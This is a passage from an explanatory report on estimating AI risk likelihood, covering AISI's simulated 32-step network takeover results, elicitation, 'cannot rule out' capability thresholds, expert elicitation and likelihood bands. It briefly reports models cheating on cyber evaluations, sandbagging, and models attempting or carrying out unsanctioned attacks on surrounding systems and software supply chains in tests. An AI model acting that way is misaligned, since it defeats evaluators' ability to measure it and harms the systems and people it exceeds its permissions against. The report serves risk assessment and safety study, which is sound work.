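Test scores are evidence only about *C*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and capability scores as an input to a risk model.

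For the network takeover, let *U* be 0.6 and *H* be 0.5 over one year. These figures are invented, but a service with millions of users will probably have a few who want to break into something.

| *C* | Probability of the mishap | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | Remote |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | Occasional |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | Probable |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | Frequent |

Halving *U* would change the category only in the last row. Sensible people can disagree about *C* by a factor of 500, so nearly all of the disagreement about the category comes from *C*. This would not hold for every hazard. If the harm also required a rare material, *H* might be tiny and as uncertain as *C*. Once a model has shown the capability, *C* is 1 and the category depends only on *U* and *H*.

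*C* itself has two parts. If *m* is the chance that the model already has the capability and the tests missed it, and *a* is the chance that it appears during the period if it is not there yet, then

*C* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*.

Say that *m* is 1 percent and that each month brings a 4 percent chance of a new version with the capability.

| What the estimate covers | *C* | Probability of the mishap | Category |
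|---|---|---|---|
| The present version only | 0.01 | 0.003 | Occasional |
| Any version released within a month | 0.05 | 0.015 | Probable |
| Any version released within a year | 0.39 | 0.12 | Frequent |

The table keeps *U* and *H* fixed, but a longer period also gives people more time to misuse the model, so the real spread would be wider. A rating that doesn't specify a period could correspond to any of these rows.

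### The 32-step network attack

The best public record of an AI system gaining a new capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

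Before April 2026, no model had taken over the whole network. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts.

By the time AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model's weights. The newer checkpoint finished AISI's first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The difference between three and six finishes is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

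Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people considered the alarm over Mythos exaggerated, arguing that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Mythos was less exceptional, but *C* for the industry is higher, because two developers reached similar capabilities within weeks of each other.

Completing this network also differs considerably from causing a real mishap. AISI notes that its network has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. It is still unknown whether the model could take over a well-defended one.

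### The category just before

An assessor in late March 2026 would have been mistaken to rate it "improbable" that some new model would finish the 32 steps just because none had done so before. The evidence available that month was enough to see why.

Six models had made 40 attempts at the full budget without finishing, but Opus 4.6 had made only ten of them. If its chance of finishing were 26 percent per attempt, it would still fail ten times in a row one time in twenty. The record therefore couldn't rule out "frequent" per attempt, even for a model that had already taken the test.

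The average of 16 steps was more informative. If every step were equally hard, a model that averages 16 would pass each one about 95.3 percent of the time and finish 22 percent of the time. Ten failures in a row would then have a 9 percent chance, so the steps probably differ in difficulty, and some probably stop nearly every attempt. Still, if the steps were equally hard, a small gain at each one, from 95.3 to 97.6 percent, would raise the average to 22 steps and the chance of finishing to 46 percent. Mythos Preview finished 30 percent of the time.

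An assessor who relied on the published trend would have been misled. In February AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks (METR's measure of task length, here at 80 percent success) had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Twenty hours is 75 times as long, or about 6.2 doublings. At that pace they would take 29 months, until early 2028. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so the true starting point was somewhat higher.) At the 8-month doubling time AISI had estimated in November, the date would be late 2029.

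That sum gives the date for 80 percent success on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but a first finish needs only one success in ten, on a budget 40 times as large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* later found that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could handle from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals 13 months of progress at the February pace and would move the date from early 2028 to about the start of 2027. The assessor didn't have that figure in March, but AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, had already found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models.

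"Frequent", meaning a chance of at least 1 in 10, looks like the right category for the likelihood that some model would finish within the next year. For the next month, "probable" would have been easy to defend. Both judgments benefit from hindsight, and a single event can't show whether 15 percent or 80 percent would have been the better forecast. A more precise estimate would have had to come from specialists, whose forecasting record also needs checking.

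Later results show that the statement must also name whose model it is about. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which raises *U*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model of June 2026, got about as far through the 32 steps as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On AISI's evidence, the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If that gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump. A full attempt by GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for Opus 4.6, so price would deter few attackers.

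### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If abilities arrive without warning, an assessor has little basis for estimating *C*. Researchers have argued over whether they do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but above a certain size the score rose sharply. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have forecast continued failure.

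Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the leaps came from the scoring. If an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance per digit | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

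If a test accepts only perfect answers, a model's arithmetic score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even when its accuracy on each digit improves by equal amounts. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that GPT-3's progress on arithmetic became smooth when answers received partial credit. It also shows, with a larger set of test questions, that the small models were doing better than chance.

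*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this happens even with smooth scoring.

The 32-step attack gives some support to each view. Models went from finishing it in none of ten attempts to finishing it in three of ten, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, so anyone tracking the steps had some warning. That warning was available only because AISI had divided the attack into steps and counted them, which nobody can do for a hazard they haven't thought of. An intruder also gains little from completing only some of the steps, so the completion rate, which changed more abruptly, is often the measure that matters for harm. Smooth measures can also jump. Mythos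 Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trends that AISI had fitted to task length, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Testers can give it more tokens, better tools, more attempts or some extra training. If they do little of this, the model may fail because of the test rather than its own limits, so *m*, the chance that the tests missed the capability, stays high.

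An assessor might think before a test that there is a 30 percent chance the model has the capability. If a capable model would pass a quick test only 40 percent of the time, then after a failure the chance is

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

If the model fails a thorough test that a capable model passes 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 2 percent. With *U* and *H* as before, the mishap stays at "probable" or above if the model fails the quick test, and drops to "occasional" if it fails the thorough one.

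The token budget alone can decide whether a model passes a test. According to AISI, no model finished the 32 steps on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have scored Mythos Preview as unable to do it. About 8 percent of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and these usually matter most for a serious hazard.

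More compute helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above usual. Ten times the normal budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A far larger increase added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. Letting models submit an answer repeatedly raised scores on all five benchmarks where this was tried, including by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions.

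How a model's score changes as it uses more tokens helps to separate inability from a poor test. On the 32 steps, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so their scores are lower bounds. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, which is much better evidence that it couldn't go further. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a plateau may come from the set-up, such as limited opportunities to refine an answer, and that other tools might raise the score.

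Tests can also overestimate a model's capability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill. Sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, has the opposite effect. Giving the model more tokens doesn't prevent sandbagging, and AISI has tested ten methods for detecting it.

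### From "how likely" to "cannot rule out"

A developer could argue that a weak model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm in question. In 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument needs a test that the model fails. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even on the small budget, so tests like these can no longer show that such a model lacks a capability.

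Some developers therefore ask whether they can rule the capability out instead of estimating *C*. If they can't, they apply the safeguards meant for a model that has it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI had come to its conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert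 assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the company to slow development until the safeguards were in place.

The wording then got stronger. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI now believed Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better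 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4. It had designed these protections for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

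A designation establishes *C* but not *U* or *H*. OpenAI said Astra could cause severe cyber harm through misuse by an attacker or through unauthorized action by the model itself. To test for unauthorized action, it gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra attempted none. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true because they come from different tests, which means that *U* for misfires depends heavily on the situation the model is in.

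### What the rule gains and loses

The main advantage of the "cannot rule out" rule is that it doesn't require a probability. OpenAI could act within a day of reaching its conclusion, without waiting for experts to agree on whether *C* was 20 or 70 percent. The rule also improves the incentives for testing. A developer could avoid safeguards that applied only to proven capabilities by testing on a small budget, but under this rule the safeguards stay on while doubt remains. This works only if someone judges the doubt honestly, and so far that has usually been the developer itself.

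The drawback is that the rule can't rank hazards, because a 2 percent doubt and a 90 percent doubt lead to the same safeguards. Older standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and this rule leaves out probability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe more generally in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that new safety practices for frontier AI often diverge from established risk management and may even undermine it.

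A defender can reply that ranking matters less when the harm is catastrophic and the safeguards are affordable. If the safeguards cost $20 million and an unprotected model with the capability would cause $2 billion of harm on average, the safeguards are worth buying whenever *C* is above 1 percent, so there is no need to settle whether it is 20 or 70 percent. This is a good reply, but it reintroduces a probability. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so "cannot rule out" must mean that the doubt exceeds some tolerance, which the developer has chosen even if it hasn't stated it.

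The other objection is that doubt is cheap. Elicitation is never complete, so a critic can always propose one more tool or a larger budget. Even with fair tests, if a developer checks a harmless model for 30 independent hazards and each check has a 10 percent chance of leaving some doubt, the model will trigger the rule at least once with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

If nearly every model triggers it, people will start to treat the safeguards as a formality.

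So far, the rule has not stopped developers from ruling a capability out, at least when the threshold was well above what the model could do. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" rather than "Critical", and Anthropic ruled out a need for the next level up when it applied its protections to Opus 4. Ruling a capability out gets harder as models approach a threshold. The developer can then limit doubts that are easy to raise by fixing in advance what evidence will be enough. For the network takeover, it might require ten attempts at 100 million tokens each, a score that has stopped rising with the token budget, and an average below a stated number of steps. Its rising score alone would have kept Opus 4.6 from meeting that standard, two months before Mythos Preview finished the attack.

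However, a fixed standard doesn't rank hazards. If a developer can't rule out four hazards but has the staff to build strong safeguards against only one this month, it still has to decide which is most likely.

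## Probabilities from expert judgment

The developer can ask specialists which of its four hazards is most likely. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists, and nuclear engineers have long used it for accidents too rare to estimate from past records. One of the most detailed public attempts in AI comes from SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its method in six steps.

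### From a scenario to a number

The modelers begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine published lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 combinations. They discard those that history or common sense makes implausible, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military network. They include a few unprecedented scenarios but concede that their selection still favors attacks that have happened before.

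They then split each scenario into quantities that a specialist can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds once the earlier steps have, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attack large companies five times a year. A group has to get in with a deceptive email (probability 0.3), create and install working malware (0.25), and then steal data or collect a ransom (0.4). The expected number of successful attacks is

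20 × 5 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 3 a year.

At $10 million each, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If the attacks fall evenly on 500 companies, each company has about a 0.006 chance of a successful attack in a year, which is "occasional" on the military standard's example scale. (The figures are invented except for the 0.25, which professional forecasters estimated for SaferAI.)

Deciding how finely to split a scenario takes judgment. Narrow steps are easier for specialists to estimate and for modelers to match with tests of AI ability. But real attackers may take routes that the listed steps leave out, and a specialist who estimates the whole break-in at once may allow for those routes without naming them. Specialists who estimate narrow steps may also picture different attacks, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any attack they had in mind.

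In the third step, the modelers estimate a baseline value for every quantity, assuming a world without AI assistance. They rely mostly on incident reports and historical frequencies, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test whether reviewers would catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. A scenario in which an AI system gets out of control has no such baseline, because it can't happen without AI.

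To account for AI, the modelers assign each quantity a benchmark whose tasks resemble that step of the attack, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Specialists then consider tasks at about five levels of difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely the step is to succeed if the attackers have a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The modelers interpolate between the answers to get a curve, which lets them update the estimate from a new model's benchmark score without reconvening the panel.

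The last step is to combine everything in a simulation, which relies on how the specialists express their uncertainty.

### Ranges as well as best guesses

SaferAI collects the answers under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each specialist studies the material and makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but members don't have to agree. Each member may then revise their own estimate, and the organizers combine the final estimates mathematically.

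For every figure, a specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The organizers ask for all four to reduce overconfidence. They fit a curve to each answer, using a beta distribution for probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as attempts per year they use a PERT distribution, whose mean is

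(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6,

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve and *m* is its peak. If the curve runs from 2 to 20 attempts with its peak at 5, the mean is (2 + 20 + 20) ÷ 6 = 7. The expected damage is then 40 percent higher than the best guess of 5 would imply, only because the specialist thinks that a large surprise is more likely to be upward.

A computer draws a value for each quantity from these curves, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results support statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". However, the curves represent uncertainty about the average attack, not how much attacks differ from one another. Murray and colleagues therefore expect to underestimate the risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage, and advise modeling such extremes separately. A single scenario can also take specialists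 up to a month of part-time work.

### The pilot and the nine cyber models

SaferAI first tried the approach on one step of one attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy working malware with a model's help. The study used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330 minutes.

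The experts met online for two hours. They had 15 minutes for each task to make a first estimate, discuss it and revise it. Seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, so the results may rest on only five complete sets. Starting from the baseline of 25 percent, the experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

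Putting these figures into the invented example changes only one factor in the product:

| Chance of working malware | Successful attacks a year | Chance per company per year | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, no AI | 3 | 0.006 | Occasional |
| 0.35, models of the time | 4.2 | 0.0084 | Occasional |
| 0.40, hardest tasks solved, low estimate | 4.8 | 0.0096 | Occasional |
| 0.65, hardest tasks solved, high estimate | 7.8 | 0.016 | Probable |

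The experts estimated the chance of success for a group that already had full use of the model, either by evading its safeguards or by obtaining its weights. If only half the groups get full use of it, the high estimate of 0.65 falls to an average of 0.45 across all groups, and the last row only just remains "probable".

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built nine complete models of cyberattacks. Nine specialists gave two rounds of estimates for one of them. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability of 0.25 can at most quadruple, while nothing limits how many more attacks AI might make possible. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

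In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and systems that solved the whole benchmark raised it much further. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mostly increased their chance of success. The human panel covered only one scenario, so language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other eight. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

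The method also gives the same risk estimate to every model that solves all the tasks in a benchmark, even if some are more capable than others. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

An attack with five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, succeeds with probability

0.3⁵ = 0.0024.

If AI raises the probability of every step to 0.5, the overall probability is 0.031, thirteen times as high. Modest help therefore matters a great deal if it applies to every step.

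Now suppose that nobody knows whether a new model is weak or strong at this kind of work. If it is weak, every step has a 0.1 chance, and if it is strong, every step has a 0.5 chance. The two are equally likely, so the average for each step is still 0.3. The chance of a complete attack, however, is

(0.1⁵ + 0.5⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.016,

more than six times the figure for independent steps. The category also changes, from "occasional" to "probable". Nearly all of the 0.016 comes from the case in which the model is strong, and an assessor who averages the estimates step by step before multiplying loses that case.

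SaferAI's simulation captures some of this because each run takes all its values from a single specialist. If half the panel answers 0.1 for every step and the other half answers 0.5, the simulation gives 0.016. If every specialist instead answers 0.3 with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, the simulation draws each step separately from that range, so high draws for some steps are combined with low draws for others, and the average falls to 0.0024. The panel is about equally uncertain about the model in both cases, so the gap comes from how the simulation handles that uncertainty.

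Statisticians can link quantities with tools such as copulas, which control how the quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about this work, one of the modelers explained why SaferAI had not used copulas. The specialists would have had to estimate more numbers, and it wasn't clear that the benefit would outweigh the extra work. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five parameters to 45 in one with ten. They also consider the assumption of independence rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too.

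An error in the benchmark score may matter more than all these links, because every estimate starts from that score. If weak elicitation or sandbagging lowered it, the estimates for every step of every scenario are too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would dominate every other parameter if someone added it to the model.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which conditions influence others. Each condition has a table giving its probability for every combination of the conditions that point to it. SaferAI also uses one for its final calculation, mainly to join the steps of an attack. For example, if a group can try both a deceptive email, with a 0.3 chance of success, and a software flaw, with a 0.2 chance, and the two attempts are independent, it gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

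Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, use the network to represent the wider conditions that determine whether a threat crosses a risk threshold, including the defenders' abilities and safeguards, rather than to follow one attack in detail. A regulator could then define the threshold as a probability and attach a consequence to it, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Their case study is AI-assisted phishing.

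The five-step attack shows what a network can add. Let "the model is strong" be a condition with an arrow to each step. Before any test, the chance of a complete attack is 0.016. Suppose testers now watch the model succeed at the first step. A strong model does this half the time and a weak one a tenth of the time, so the chance that the model is strong rises from 0.5 to

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83.

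The chance that it also completes the other four steps is then about 0.83 × 0.5⁴ = 0.052. An assessor who treated the steps as independent would not update on the first success and would still estimate 0.3⁴, or 0.008.

The main difficulty is filling in the probability tables. A yes-or-no condition needs 8 probabilities if three other yes-or-no conditions influence it and 1,024 if ten do, and most would have to come from experts. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

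### Language models in place of experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as malware or virology well, and those who do have little time. SaferAI therefore had a language model estimate the same quantities while playing five cybersecurity experts, each with a detailed professional background, and averaged the answers.

On the scenario that the human panel had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the human ones. Their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and so was the total risk. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts were also more certain than the people, especially about very capable AI. That certainty deserves little weight, because one model played all five experts, so their agreement mostly reflects what that model learned in training.

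*Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the case for going further with panels of language models, because they are cheap and fast enough to cover thousands of estimates and keep up with changing threats, and anyone can rerun and audit them. In Delphi methods, an older family that includes IDEA, experts make estimates, see one another's answers and estimate again.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where many of the experts wanted to see whether simulated estimates could work, and thought it promising that such estimates had correlated strongly with human ones. But correlation is a weak test, because a panel whose every answer was a tenth of the correct figure would correlate perfectly with the truth and still place many hazards one category too low. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the model making the estimate may be of the same kind as the model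 being assessed.

### How well experts do when someone can check

An assessor can't check a forecast of a rare catastrophe until much too late, but can test the forecaster on other questions. In the best-known method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, the analyst mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn and the expert doesn't know. If an expert gives ten ranges and claims 90 percent confidence in each, about nine should contain the true answer. An expert whose confidence was justified would get five or fewer right only about once in 600 such tests. The method then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. In several dozen applications in other fields, Cooke and his collaborators have found that many experts' ranges miss the true answer far more often than the experts claim. SaferAI gives its specialists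 some calibration practice, but its simulation weights them all equally.

There are few seed questions about AI risk, and one of the best came from a laboratory study. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the forecasts with the results.

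| Median forecast or result | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages imply that only about four people succeeded with the models' help, so the trial measured the success rate imprecisely. But so few successes would have been unlikely if the true rate had been above about 13 percent, and the median forecast was twice that. Specialists in the subject did worst, although Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

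AI benchmark scores have generally risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what models can do on tests but overestimated what a novice could do with a model in mid-2025. SaferAI asks its specialists to make the same kind of judgment, using a test score to estimate what an attacker achieves in practice. One biology trial can't show that the cyber estimates are too high, but it is a reason to doubt the specialists' ranges as well as their best guesses.

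The institute has also asked for probabilities of the catastrophe itself. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 biology and biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median rose fivefold, to 1.5 percent, if AI gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts could not estimate either risk from a count of past events.

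### Numbers that nobody can validate

Jackson and colleagues say the central difficulty is that AI risk models can't be checked against records, as insurers check flood models. The catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Small changes in poorly known inputs can also change the output greatly. And since any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, the experts at the workshop suspected that many present methods give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

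Defenders of quantification mainly reply that verbal ratings are worse. A committee that calls a risk "significant" has also made assumptions about attackers, defenses and damage, but nobody can inspect them. Defenders point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an adviser asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the US nuclear regulator rejected part of it. But because the study stated its data and assumptions, critics could attack particular ones and later analysts could correct them.

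SaferAI has begun to make its work checkable in this way. One of its ransomware models predicts that once AI systems solve a second hacking benchmark, BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, either the estimate or an assumption behind it was wrong. Trials like Active Site's can also test single steps without waiting for a whole disaster.

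The reply is a good reason to publish the calculation, but not to rely on its result alone. In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, regulation combines probabilities with firm requirements for events that must not happen. The workshop's experts also saw value in building several risk models on different assumptions. Two models might give estimates of yearly damage that differ by a factor of ten but still show that the same safeguard out of three would reduce it most, which may be all a company needs for its decision.

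### When the range covers several categories

An expert estimate is usually a range, which may be wider than one likelihood category. Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more. On the military standard's example scale, 0.005 percent is "remote", 0.3 percent is "occasional" and 1 percent is "probable".

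Before narrowing such a range, an engineer should check whether the decision depends on it. For a mishap that can kill someone, every category in that range means a serious or high risk, so the users' representative has to agree whichever forecaster is right. For a critical mishap, such as the $3 million loss of billing records, the same range would give risk levels from medium to high, so someone would have to settle on one figure.

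The choice of average can decide the category. Suppose four specialists put the yearly probability of a mishap at 0.00005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.05. The median is 0.003, which is "occasional", and the mean is 0.014, which is "probable". If the decision-maker has no reason to trust one specialist over another, the mean is the right figure, because it is the probability that results from giving each estimate an equal chance of being correct. The median does not reflect how high the highest estimate is.

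The drawback of the mean is that one specialist's estimate accounts for nearly nine tenths of it. Cooke's seed questions can show whether that specialist deserves equal weight. In the outbreak survey, such a check would have changed little. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the laboratory trial and related questions gave a median of 0.18 percent, which falls in the "occasional" category, as does the median for the whole group.

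How to estimate a probability also depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rough sense of direction may be enough for choosing among safeguards. In the example, a regulator might take the highest answer and write "probable", while a company deciding which of its four hazards to work on first could compare the means. Either should record all four answers beside the category so that a later assessor can see how much they differ.

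## Coarse bands and verbal ratings without data

Many assessors have to fill in a likelihood field without a panel of specialists or a test that resembles real use. They can enter a wide numerical band, a word such as "low", a range of several categories, or a statement that nobody can estimate the likelihood. The choice affects how much a later reader can learn from the entry and whether later events could show it was wrong.

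### Bands a factor of ten wide

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, took the nuclear industry's method of splitting accidents into steps and built a spreadsheet workbook that applies it to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors choose a band for each likelihood because a single figure for an unprecedented event would look more precise than anyone could justify. At the start, they state the period that the probability covers, such as one year or five.

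| Likelihood level | Probability | Example in the workbook's scale |
|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more | Rolling a six |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A mediocre bowler's perfect game |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Triplets from a natural pregnancy |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal |
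| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Lightning striking a given person this year |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Winning a major lottery with one ticket |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine |

The military standard's "remote" covers three of these bands, LL-3 to LL-5. No band covers probabilities between 1 in 1 trillion and 1 in 100 million, so an assessor who estimates 1 in 1 billion must choose between LL-0 and LL-1.

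Severity has six levels. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. The bands widen from a factor of 20 at level 1 to more than 100 at level 5, because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm from AI to cascade through society. A matrix then turns likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. A harm at severity level 6 gets a risk level of 7 even if its likelihood is only LL-3.

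### The log-cleaning agent's path

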